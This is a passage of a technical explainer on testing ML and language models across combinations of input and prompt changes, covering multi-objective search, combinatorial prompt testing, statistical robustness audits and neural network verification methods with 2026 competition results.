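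The second measure is there because a search for damage alone tends to end with inputs that nobody could recognize. TESTNAV therefore looks for configurations that lower accuracy a lot and alter the input little. These aims conflict, so there is usually no single best configuration. Take four configurations with these results:

| Configuration | Drop in accuracy | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
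| A | 10 points | 0.9 |
| B | 30 points | 0.7 |
| C | 25 points | 0.6 |
| D | 50 points | 0.3 |

B *dominates* C because it does more damage and keeps the input closer to the original. Nothing dominates A, B or D. TESTNAV searches for the *Pareto front*, the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates.

It uses NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with several aims:

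1. Pick 110 configurations at random and run the model on the whole test set under each.
2. Combine the levels of pairs of configurations and alter some at random, to create new configurations.
3. Run the new ones, skipping any that have already been run.
4. Rank old and new together. The configurations that nothing dominates come first, then those that nothing dominates once the first group is removed, and so on.
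5. Keep the best 110. If a group doesn't fit as a whole, prefer configurations whose results differ most from their neighbors'.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The output is a ranked list of configurations for a person to inspect.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues tried this on photographs, on pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing, and on two sets of programming problems. Each test had four factors with six levels apiece, which gives 1,296 configurations. They also ran all 1,296 to find the true front, which contained between 12 and 30 configurations. TESTNAV had to run between 35.8% and 89.3% of the configurations, or roughly 460 to 1,160, to find the whole front. It was up to 2.15 times faster than other methods that also found the whole front.

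The next table shows how early each method found the front. A method that found the whole front immediately would score close to 1, and a random order scores about 0.5. "Greedy" moves to the best neighboring configuration until no neighbor is better, then restarts elsewhere. "Genetic" is a genetic algorithm that uses a single score, the lower of damage and similarity.

| Task and similarity measure | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
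|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Photographs, KID | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Question pairs, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Question pairs, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval code, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval code, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP code, chrF | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
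| MBPP code, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV always beat random order, but it came first in only three of the eight rows, the same number as greedy search. The comparison may slightly favor TESTNAV, because the researchers chose its settings from 64 candidates by testing them on the same four benchmarks. They suggest that it works best when the front is broad, as with photographs, but a tester won't know the front's shape beforehand.

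A search for damage alone scored between 0.185 and 0.384, worse than random order, presumably because it tried the most heavily altered inputs first. A search for similarity alone, which ignored the model's errors, scored between 0.612 and 0.771, and its top score was higher than any of TESTNAV's. Much of the front must therefore lie among mild changes, and trying the mildest configurations first may be nearly as good as using a genetic algorithm.

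TESTNAV's results depend on the measure of similarity. For photographs, the front had 27 configurations with either measure. With SSIM, which compares each image with its original, 21 of the 27 changed one or two factors. With KID, which compares the whole set of altered images with the originals, 11 of the 27 did.

The front also describes averages over a test set, and a configuration that barely lowers average accuracy can still break a few important inputs. Some configurations on the front change only one factor, so a tester looking for joint failures still has to compare each input's results with its results when each factor is changed alone. If other models have already been tested on the same configurations, the tester can also decide what to run first by using an order learned from those models' failures, as in Wan and Wang's experiment.

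### Predicting large combinations from small ones

TestifAI, the earlier tool by Arif and colleagues, runs every configuration with at most two changes and predicts the results of the rest. With three factors at six levels each, it runs 91 of the 216 configurations and predicts the other 125. With four factors, it runs 171 of 1,296.

TestifAI also runs fewer test inputs by sending them in batches of 100 and stopping once accuracy has changed by less than half a percentage point over the last three batches.

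TestifAI can then use the chi-squared test described earlier to check whether the changes act independently. The test divides each gap between measured and predicted accuracy by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. With 75 two-change tests, the total should be around 75 if the changes act independently, and a total above about 96 would be unlikely by chance. This threshold is approximate because the same inputs appear in every test. If the changes pass, TestifAI can also multiply the accuracies for single changes to predict accuracy on larger combinations.

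Independence between each pair of changes doesn't guarantee independence among three, though Arif and colleagues consider it likely in realistic cases. Suppose a model answers four questions correctly, but blur makes it fail questions 3 and 4, typing errors make it fail 2 and 4, and dim lighting makes it fail 1 and 4. Each change alone leaves 50% correct, and each pair leaves one question, or 25%, as independence predicts. For all three together, independence predicts 12.5%, but the model answers every question wrong.

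When the changes are not independent, TestifAI predicts accuracy with a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts the configurations into groups using questions such as "is the blur above level 2?", and predicts the average accuracy of the tested configurations in each group. Arif and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, driving scenes, traffic signs and question pairs, and report an aggregate error below 7% with 60–80% fewer model runs. Skipping the three-change configurations saves 58% of the runs. Stopping early raised the saving to as much as 83%, but saved nothing extra on the question pairs.

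The forest also predicted better when trained on the small combinations than on an equal number of random configurations. But Arif and colleagues chose the forest's settings using real three-change results, which someone using the tool to avoid those tests wouldn't have.

The error for a single configuration can be much larger than 7%. Over 90% of the predictions for the 216 configurations were within 10 points of the true accuracy, but these include the configurations the forest had learned from, which it naturally predicts well. Up to 21 predictions were off by more than 10 points. If those were all for the 125 untested configurations, up to one in six untested configurations had an error that large. In the region where all three changes were at level 3 or higher, even the average over 27 configurations was off by up to 10.9 points.

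A variation on the earlier toy model shows how wrong these predictions can be. Every input has a score of 2.5 − a − b − c, where a, b and c are the strengths of three changes, each at one of six levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The model is right when the score is positive. Any two changes at full strength leave a score of 0.5, so accuracy is 100% in every test with one or two changes. Independence then predicts 100% for three changes, and so does the forest, because its training data contains no failures. But the model gets every input wrong in the ten configurations where the strengths add up to 2.6 or more. Averaged over all 216 configurations, the prediction error is 4.6 percentage points, well below the 7% that TestifAI reports.

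The forest can't avoid this mistake because each of its predictions is an average of accuracies in its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one measured with one or two changes. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in an aggregate. If the forest is 20 points too high on half of the configurations and 20 points too low on the other half, the aggregate error is zero.

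Arif and colleagues recommend adding some three-change tests if larger combinations might behave differently. In the toy model, one test with all three changes at full strength would be enough. Recording the model's scores, where they are available, would help even more. Each change alone lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.5, and adding up the three effects correctly predicts −0.5. Duan and colleagues found that this kind of addition accounted for most joint failures under two changes, so it may often reveal a problem that doesn't show up in right-or-wrong results.

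### What finding no failure proves

The gradient search would easily make this toy model fail, because the error grows with each strength and the search would push all three to 1. But suppose the score stayed at 2.5 until all three strengths were above 0.9, and then dropped to −0.5. The gradient would be zero almost everywhere, and the search would succeed only if its random starting strengths were all above 0.9, which happens about once in a thousand starts. If the search finds nothing, the tester knows only that the model was right on the altered images the search tried.

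TESTNAV would have to find one failing configuration among 216. No other configuration would show any damage, so only the similarity measure would guide the search, and it favors mild changes. Running configurations in random order would take about 108 runs on average to find the failure. Still, TESTNAV gets an exact result for the whole test set from each configuration it runs, so a search that covers all 216 rules out failures on those inputs at those levels. A search that stops early rules them out only for the configurations it ran, and TESTNAV has no way to detect when the search is complete. In one comparison on photographs, Arif, Hartung and colleagues allowed TESTNAV five times as many proposals as there were configurations, but it found only 99.3% of the front because it kept proposing configurations it had already run.

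TestifAI would again predict 100% everywhere. If it runs the full test set without stopping early, its results show that no configuration with one or two changes causes a failure on those inputs. For three changes, it predicts that there are no failures but doesn't test for them.

Even testing all 216 configurations would miss a failure that occurs only when all three strengths are between 0.85 and 0.95, because no level between 0.8 and 1 is tested. Ruling out such a failure requires a proof that covers every strength in the range.

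## Testing language models across combinations of prompt changes

The strength of a blur or a brightness change can take any value in a range, but most changes to a prompt, the text given to a language model, can't be measured this way. For example, people can ask the same question in countless ways that don't fall on a numeric scale. Testers therefore have to write out each level of a change by hand, and they can easily change more than they meant to.

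### Turning a prompt into factors

Take a prompt that begins "Mia is flying to Australia" and then asks a multiple-choice question. A tester could vary seven factors:

| Factor | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | What is the capital of Australia? | What is the country's capital? |
| Added context | none | Her next stop is New Zealand. |
| Option order | Sydney, Canberra, Wellington, Perth | Perth, Wellington, Canberra, Sydney |
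| Answer format | the letter only | a reason, then the letter |
| Language | English | Norwegian |
| System instruction | none | Reply with a single character. |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |

A system instruction is text that a developer places ahead of the user's message. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks each word. The seven factors, with two levels each, give 128 configurations, but six tests are enough to cover every pair of levels from any two factors.

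Some of those pairs don't belong in the tests. The new wording alone still refers to Australia, and the remark about New Zealand alone is harmless because the question names Australia. With both changes, though, "the country" most naturally means New Zealand, so a model that answers Wellington is right. Another pair is impossible to obey because a model can't give a reason in a single character.

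It is also hard to change one factor without changing others. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) tests all four combinations of question language and answer language, using English and Norwegian. The prompt contains only the question when the two languages match, but includes a cue such as "answer in Norwegian:" when they differ. The researchers point out that a difference between conditions may therefore come from the cue rather than the languages. Putting an explicit cue in all four prompts would remove part of the problem.

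In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the "format change" for reasoning questions also adds an instruction to think step by step, so any change in score may come from the extra reasoning. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) uses four versions of a question, each with different wording and a different order of the four options. If a model does worse on one version, either the wording or the order could be the cause.

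Testers can't always control a language model's sampling settings. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tried to set the temperature to 0 for every call, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected the setting. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) repeated its experiments because outputs are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.

### Six orderings instead of 24

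Four answer options have 24 possible orders. A *sequence covering array* is a shorter list of orderings in which any t items appear in every possible order relative to one another, though not necessarily side by side. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, used this one, with t = 3:

ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

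Crossing out D leaves ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB, which are all six orders of A, B and C. Crossing out any other letter also leaves all six orders of the remaining three. No shorter list would work, because each ordering covers only one of the six orders of any three options.

The researchers took 1,465 questions in eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. They put each question to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, in its original order and in the six new ones. They counted a question as a failure if the model chose a different answer under any new ordering, whether or not either answer was correct. The table gives percentages of questions.

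| Subject | Correct in original order | Answer changed in at least 1 of 6 | Answer changed in at least 3 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 88 | 21 | 10 |
| US foreign policy | 86 | 29 | 13 |
| Geography | 83 | 30 | 14 |
| Prehistory | 73 | 45 | 26 |
| Philosophy | 72 | 50 | 25 |
| Business ethics | 63 | 63 | 39 |
| College computer science | 54 | 79 | 51 |
| Algebra | 21 | 98 | 85 |

The algebra result mostly shows that the model could not do algebra. An accuracy of 21% is no better than guessing, and a model that picks at random each time will almost never choose the same answer seven times. The marketing result is more informative, because the model answered most questions correctly and still changed its choice on a fifth of the questions.

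For four subjects, the researchers also ran all 23 new orderings. In business ethics, the array detected 63 of the 70 questions whose answer changed under at least one ordering. It detected 78% of such questions in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science and all in algebra. Of the 37 business ethics questions that passed the array, seven changed under some other ordering, a residual failure of 19%. The comparison doesn't show how well six randomly chosen orderings would have done, so it is unclear how much the array's structure helped.

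The array also misses some positions, because it covers only the relative order of the options. Even counting the original order, it never puts option A or D third, or option C second. Earlier studies that Chandrasekaran and colleagues review found that models tend to favor certain positions. A Latin square, which *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* uses for its option orders, is better suited to finding that bias because it puts every option in every position once with only four orderings.

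Chandrasekaran and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same ordering. If a model departs from its usual answer by chance on 5% of calls, seven identical copies of a question will produce at least one different answer about 30% of the time, so some of the failures in the table may have nothing to do with order. The researchers suggest testing each combination several times, but don't yet know how many times are enough.

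### Why average and consistent accuracy differ

Newer models vary in how much the order of answer options affects them. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reversed the options in a survey question about attention to politics. The share choosing one answer fell by 4.4 percentage points among human respondents and by 10.6 points for a Mistral model, but moved by half a point or less for models from OpenAI and Qwen.

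A prompt change can alter many answers even when it changes accuracy only slightly on average. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. On ambiguous cases, varying the level of detail in the grader's instructions changed its accuracy by an average of 2.1% but switched 17.5% of its verdicts. Most of the switches must have canceled out, with some verdicts becoming right and others becoming wrong.

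*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures consistency directly, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Under the benchmark's score, family pass⁴, a model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, from four tries at each of the four questions.

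The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of only 85.8% of the families, which required success every time. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. All five leaders reached 100% when only one success was required, so they were able to do these tasks, but not reliably.

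If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The leaders did better than that because their errors clustered in certain families, as Wan and Wang's joint failures clustered in certain questions. Compare two models:

- Model A always fails one of the four questions in 12 of every 100 families, and never fails anything else.
- Model B fails one question in every family, but only on one try in eight.

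Both models are about 97% accurate on a single try. Model A passes 88% of families, while Model B passes about 59% because Model B must succeed four times, with a 7/8 chance each time. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would fix nearly all of Model B's errors but would not help Model A.

The family score combines repeated tries with changed questions, so it doesn't isolate how much the changes hurt performance. Even if the question stayed the same, a model would be more likely to fail at least once in 16 tries than in four. Kelly and colleagues report a separate score for four tries at a single question. But each family consists of a seed question and three variations, without testing the same changes both separately and together, so the results don't identify failures caused by combining changes.

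The 14% of families that the leaders failed is also not their failure rate on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so a person might well fail many families under the 16-answer rule.

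Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main mistakes as misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

A test based on one wording can also make a model look worse than it is. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes a math question that Qwen3-8B, a small model, got wrong in its original wording but right in all seven rewordings.

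### Separating the effect of a change from chance

If a model answers a question with B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 32% of the time. A tester who asks once before a change and once after it will therefore often mistake random variation for an effect of the change.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test for this problem that also works when the answers are free text. Its null hypothesis is that the original and changed prompts produce the same distribution of answers. The test has five steps:

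1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the answers are in pairs. One set of similarities, P₀, compares original answers with each other. The other, P₁, compares original answers with answers to the changed prompt.
3. Measure how much P₀ and P₁ differ. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Call the result T.
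4. Mix all 2k answers together, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate T again. Do this B times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of random splits with a T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

With k = 20, P₀ contains 190 similarities and P₁ contains 400. If the change had no effect, the labels "original" and "changed" would be arbitrary, and the real split would look like any random one. If 4 of 999 random splits give a T at least as large as the real split's, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The random splits reuse the same 40 answers, so they need no further calls to the model.

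A small p-value shows that the answers changed, but not that they got worse. A medical model should change its advice when the prompt adds an important symptom, but not when the patient's name is misspelled. A large p-value means only that the test found no change in meaning as measured by the embeddings, which can miss important differences such as a single "not". Rauba and colleagues assume that equally similar answers get equally similar embeddings.

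Testing many configurations can also produce false positives. If a tester compares the unchanged prompt above with the other 127 configurations and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about six will seem to have an effect even if none does. The threshold has to be stricter when there are more comparisons, and the method allows for such corrections.

To find out whether two prompt changes interact, the tester needs repeated answers under four conditions: neither change, each change alone, and both together. Suppose a model is right on 95% of calls with the original prompt, 90% with new wording, 85% with a new option order, and 60% with both changes. If the separate effects simply added up, accuracy with both would be 80%, so the interaction is −20 percentage points.

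Testing combinations of prompt changes takes many model calls. *The Invisible Lottery* (2026), a study of how cues such as a persona or a date affect the algorithm a model chooses when writing code, reports that 35 runs per condition give only a 25% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 65%. The repeated effects it found were much larger, at 40 to 90 points. By the same formula, an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point shift takes about 170 runs per condition. Detecting a 15-point interaction takes about twice as many runs in each of the four conditions, because the calculation combines four uncertain averages instead of two.

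### Varying several prompt factors in one experiment

A full factorial experiment runs every combination of levels. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) does this for personality questionnaires given to language models. It varies four parts of the prompt, including the wording of each statement and the symbols that label the options. Each part has five versions, which makes 625 prompts for one statement and one persona. The researchers can therefore compare the versions of one part under every combination of the other three.

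*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also measures chance. In one experiment, models graded 40 items using 48 prompts and both orders of the answers under comparison, with four calls for each combination. That is 15,360 calls per model at each of three temperatures. The design separates four sources of variation:

- chance, from differences between calls with the same prompt and order
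- the prompt, from differences between the averages for the 48 prompts
- the order, from the difference between the averages for the two orders
- the interaction, which is whatever the prompt and order effects don't account for when added together

Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, showed no difference in their response to temperature beyond what chance and prompt variation could explain. But the order of the answers affected them substantially differently, so a tester who measured order sensitivity on one could not assume the result held for the other.

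*AfriSyCo* (2026) uses a smaller grid but repeats it in different words. It tests all four combinations of two features in a follow-up message that names a wrong answer. One of the features is a request to verify. The researchers write each combination in three styles and apply all 12 messages to the same 1,415 cases. Averaging over the styles makes a result less dependent on one phrasing, although the paper cautions that the average doesn't represent every possible wording.

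When a full grid is too large, a fractional design runs only a selected part of it. *TCARD* (2026) starts from 15 optional instructions, such as giving the model a role or asking it to check its work. Every prompt contains three of these instructions, so there are 455 possible prompts, and each design tests 21 of them. *TCARD* ran each tested prompt on the same 200 math problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model.

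Twenty-one results are enough to estimate the average effect of each instruction, but not the interactions between instructions, because 15 instructions form 105 pairs. Each prompt has three instructions and so contains three pairs, which means 21 prompts cover at most 63 pairs and miss at least 42. Covering every pair would take at least 35 prompts. The design suits someone choosing the best instructions for a typical problem, but a tester who wants to be sure of seeing a failure caused by any one pair needs a covering array.

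### Searching over combinations of text changes

Typing errors, synonyms and other small edits combine in too many ways for any grid. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, search for the most revealing combinations. Each test edits a text and applies the usual metamorphic relation, that the output should stay the same. The search looks for a group of tests that changes many outputs at a low cost:

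1. Pick edits at random from a list, such as deleting a character or swapping two characters, and shuffle them.
2. Put AND or OR between neighboring edits. AND applies both to the same text, and OR makes them separate tests.
3. Run the tests on a sample of texts. Score each test by the share of outputs that change, multiplied by how similar the edited texts are to the originals.
4. Count the tokens, or pieces of words, that the model reads and writes, since providers charge for them.
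5. Keep the best groups, mix and alter them, and repeat.

The similarity score has the same purpose as TESTNAV's. In the researchers' example, a light edit changes 33% of outputs and has a similarity of 0.87, so its overall score is 0.29. A heavy edit changes 68% of outputs but has a similarity of only 0.11, so its overall score is 0.07.

Hyun and colleagues compared four search algorithms with random search on two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The MOEA/D algorithm found the best groups in every case but took the most computation. Graphical changes to the text and synonyms chosen to fit the context were especially effective across tasks and models. This agrees with Wan and Wang's finding that different models share many weaknesses.

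The score averages over the tests in a group, so it doesn't account for overlap between them. Suppose two tests each change the output for the same 10 of 30 texts. Their average is 33%, and together they expose 10 texts. Two other tests might each change the output for 8 texts, with no overlap. Their average is 27%, but together they expose 16 texts. The search would rank the first pair higher, so a tester who wants to find as many fragile texts as possible should score a group by the number of distinct texts it exposes.

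A changed output may also not be an error, and one edit alone may have caused it. Before counting a failure as joint, the tester still needs to know the right answer and test each edit alone, repeating each run to rule out chance.

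## Proving a property for every input in a region

Tests at chosen levels of blur or brightness can miss a failure that lies between those levels, but a proof can cover the whole range. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the general task as taking a network F, a set of inputs X and a property P, and determining whether P(F, z) holds for every z in X.

For a classifier, the property is usually that the margin between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score stays positive:

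margin(z) > 0 for every z in X

The set X is often a box, meaning that each number in the input can take any value in its own range, regardless of the others. If ten factors can each have any strength from 0 to 1, the box contains every combination of ten strengths. A covering array with levels 0 and 1 tests only some of the box's 1,024 corners.

Verifiers prove specific properties like this one because nobody can define complete correctness for most tasks that networks do. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that recognizing a cat or translating English into Hindi has no mathematical definition. Narrower requirements are easier to define. For example, a small change to an image must not change its label, or a robot must stay below a speed limit.

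### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network whose inputs a and b are the strengths of two changes, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, and both use ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

margin = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

This model handles the two changes well at equal strength, but its margin shrinks when one is stronger than the other. The smallest margin is 0.5, at a = 1 and b = 0 or at a = 0 and b = 1. This is easy to work out by hand because h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, but a verifier needs a method that also works for thousands of neurons.

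The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*, which calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Here a − b and b − a both lie between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns both ranges into 0 to 1. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and at most 1.5. Since the lower bound is negative, the verifier must output "unknown".

The calculation is sound, because the true margin always lies within the range. But no input can produce a margin of −0.5, because h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 1, which requires a to be larger than b and b to be larger than a. Interval propagation tracks the range of each neuron but not the relations between neurons. In a deep network, the excess width of one layer's ranges feeds into the next, so the final range can be too wide to prove anything.

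Albarghouthi traces this style of proof to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a small program correct by proving a fact about each instruction and combining the facts. A network verifier does the same with each neuron, and whether it can prove the property depends on which facts it keeps.

### Bounding neurons with lines

*Linear relaxation* keeps more information by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Let z = a − b, which ranges from −1 to 1. Over that range, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two ends, so

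h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (−z + 1)/2

When the verifier adds these bounds, z cancels, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5, which is the true minimum.

If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A neuron is called stable if its input stays positive or stays negative throughout the region. Stable neurons need no approximation, because ReLU either passes the input on unchanged or returns 0, so only unstable neurons make the bounds less precise.

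Verifiers in the CROWN family start from the margin and replace each neuron with one of its lines, going back layer by layer until they have a linear formula in the inputs alone. The minimum of this formula over a box is easy to find by setting each input to one end of its range. α-CROWN refines this method by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

Other verifiers pass sets of values forward through the network. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) represents the inputs as a set, encloses the output of each layer in a new set, and checks whether the last set meets the specification. It uses zonotopes, which are sets made of a center plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number β that can take any value from −1 to 1. In the example, a = 0.5 + 0.5β₁ and b = 0.5 + 0.5β₂. Then a − b is 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂, and b − a is the same expression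 with the signs reversed. Because both expressions contain the same β₁ and β₂, the zonotope preserves the relation between the two neurons. Each ReLU adds a new β to allow for the error of approximating the ReLU with a line. The final range is 0.5 to 1.5, which is again exact.

Lines and zonotopes both preserve dependence between neurons. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* criticizes a third group of methods, based on optimization, for treating each neuron independently, and therefore adds zonotopes to them.

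### Splitting the problem into cases

Linear relaxation can still fail on a true property. Take a second network on the same box:

margin = 0.4 + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)

The input to the ReLU again ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line gives ReLU(a + b − 1) ≤ (a + b)/2. The margin is then at least 0.4 + (b − a)/2, which is −0.1 at a = 1 and b = 0, where the true margin is 0.4. Adjusting the lower line wouldn't change this bound, which uses only the upper one.

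The verifier can instead consider two cases:

- If a + b is at most 1, the neuron outputs 0, and the margin is 0.4 + b. This is at least 0.4.
- If a + b is at least 1, the neuron outputs a + b − 1, and the margin is 1.4 − a. This is also at least 0.4.

Every input belongs to one of the cases, so the property holds for the whole box. Splitting would also have let interval propagation prove the property for the first network. If a is at least b, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The other case is symmetric.

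*Branch and bound* repeats this procedure automatically. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it splits the region, bounds each part, and keeps splitting only the parts whose bounds are not positive. If it finds an input with a negative margin, it stops and reports that input as a counterexample. With 20 unstable neurons there are up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million, but a good bound can settle a part that contains thousands of them without further splitting.

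A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. On the first network, cutting the range of a in half raises the interval bound from −0.5 to 0, which is not quite enough. Cutting the range of b in half as well gives four smaller boxes, and interval propagation proves a margin of at least 0.5 on each. Cutting every range in half gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² boxes for a small color photograph, which has 3,072 input numbers. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ones (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

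### Exact solvers

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. Once a case fixes every unstable neuron as on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming finds its exact minimum. Other complete methods encode the whole problem as constraints for a solver.

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, one of the first of these tools, in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming, to handle ReLU, and it splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, uses a technique from solvers for logic problems. It records each combination of neuron states that leads to a contradiction and skips every later case that contains that combination.

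*Mixed-integer programming* gives each unstable neuron a variable d, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with input z between l and u, and output h, the constraints are:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u × d

h ≤ z − l × (1 − d)

In the first network, l = −1 and u = 1. Setting d = 1 forces h to equal z, and setting d = 0 forces h to equal 0, so the constraints describe ReLU exactly. The solver looks for the smallest margin that satisfies them all.

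Such solvers usually begin by letting d take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. The last two constraints are then h ≤ d and h ≤ z + 1 − d, and averaging them gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2, the same line that linear relaxation uses. The solver then branches on d, which is a form of branch and bound with tighter but slower calculations at each step. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for the smaller networks it verifies.

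### How hard verification can be

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper with the proof that verification is NP-hard. For ReLU networks with linear specifications, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, and a method that quickly decided the question for every network would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

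The proof of hardness turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", and the problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron

ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron for each clause, the network's first output is 1 minus their sum, and it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

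A box also contains fractions, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause neuron for any formula. The network therefore needs a second output, the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes the first output 1 and the second 0 exists only if the formula has a solution, so a verifier that can decide whether one exists can solve 3-SAT.

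This construction uses one neuron for each clause and two for each variable. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition builds networks of the same size from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organizers know the right answer to every problem in advance.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it is a poor guide to how hard any particular network is to verify. For example, four tools solved all 100 of the SAT ReLU problems. It also doesn't limit verifiers that may output "unknown". Interval propagation, for example, takes only a small multiple of the time needed to run the network once. This is why, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes, most verifiers for large networks are sound but incomplete.

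NP-completeness also doesn't prove that verification takes exponential time. That requires a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the hypothesis is true, some networks take time exponential in their size to verify, because the construction above adds so few neurons.

An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow discussed the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables. Lower bounds for verification that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. The NP-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP remains open.

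The refutation is unlikely to make verifiers faster soon. The divisor √log n is only about 2 for a hundred variables and 4 for a million, so the running time still grows much faster than any polynomial. The algorithm solves 3-SAT rather than verification, and translating a network with real-valued weights into 3-SAT could produce a formula much larger than the network.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each *instance* consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. Ladner and colleagues ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It lost 150 points for a wrong answer, so a guess was worthwhile only if it had a better than 94%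 chance of being right. The organizers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. The table shows the results for all 13 tools. The last column counts both wrong answers and claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

| Tool | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported |
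|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
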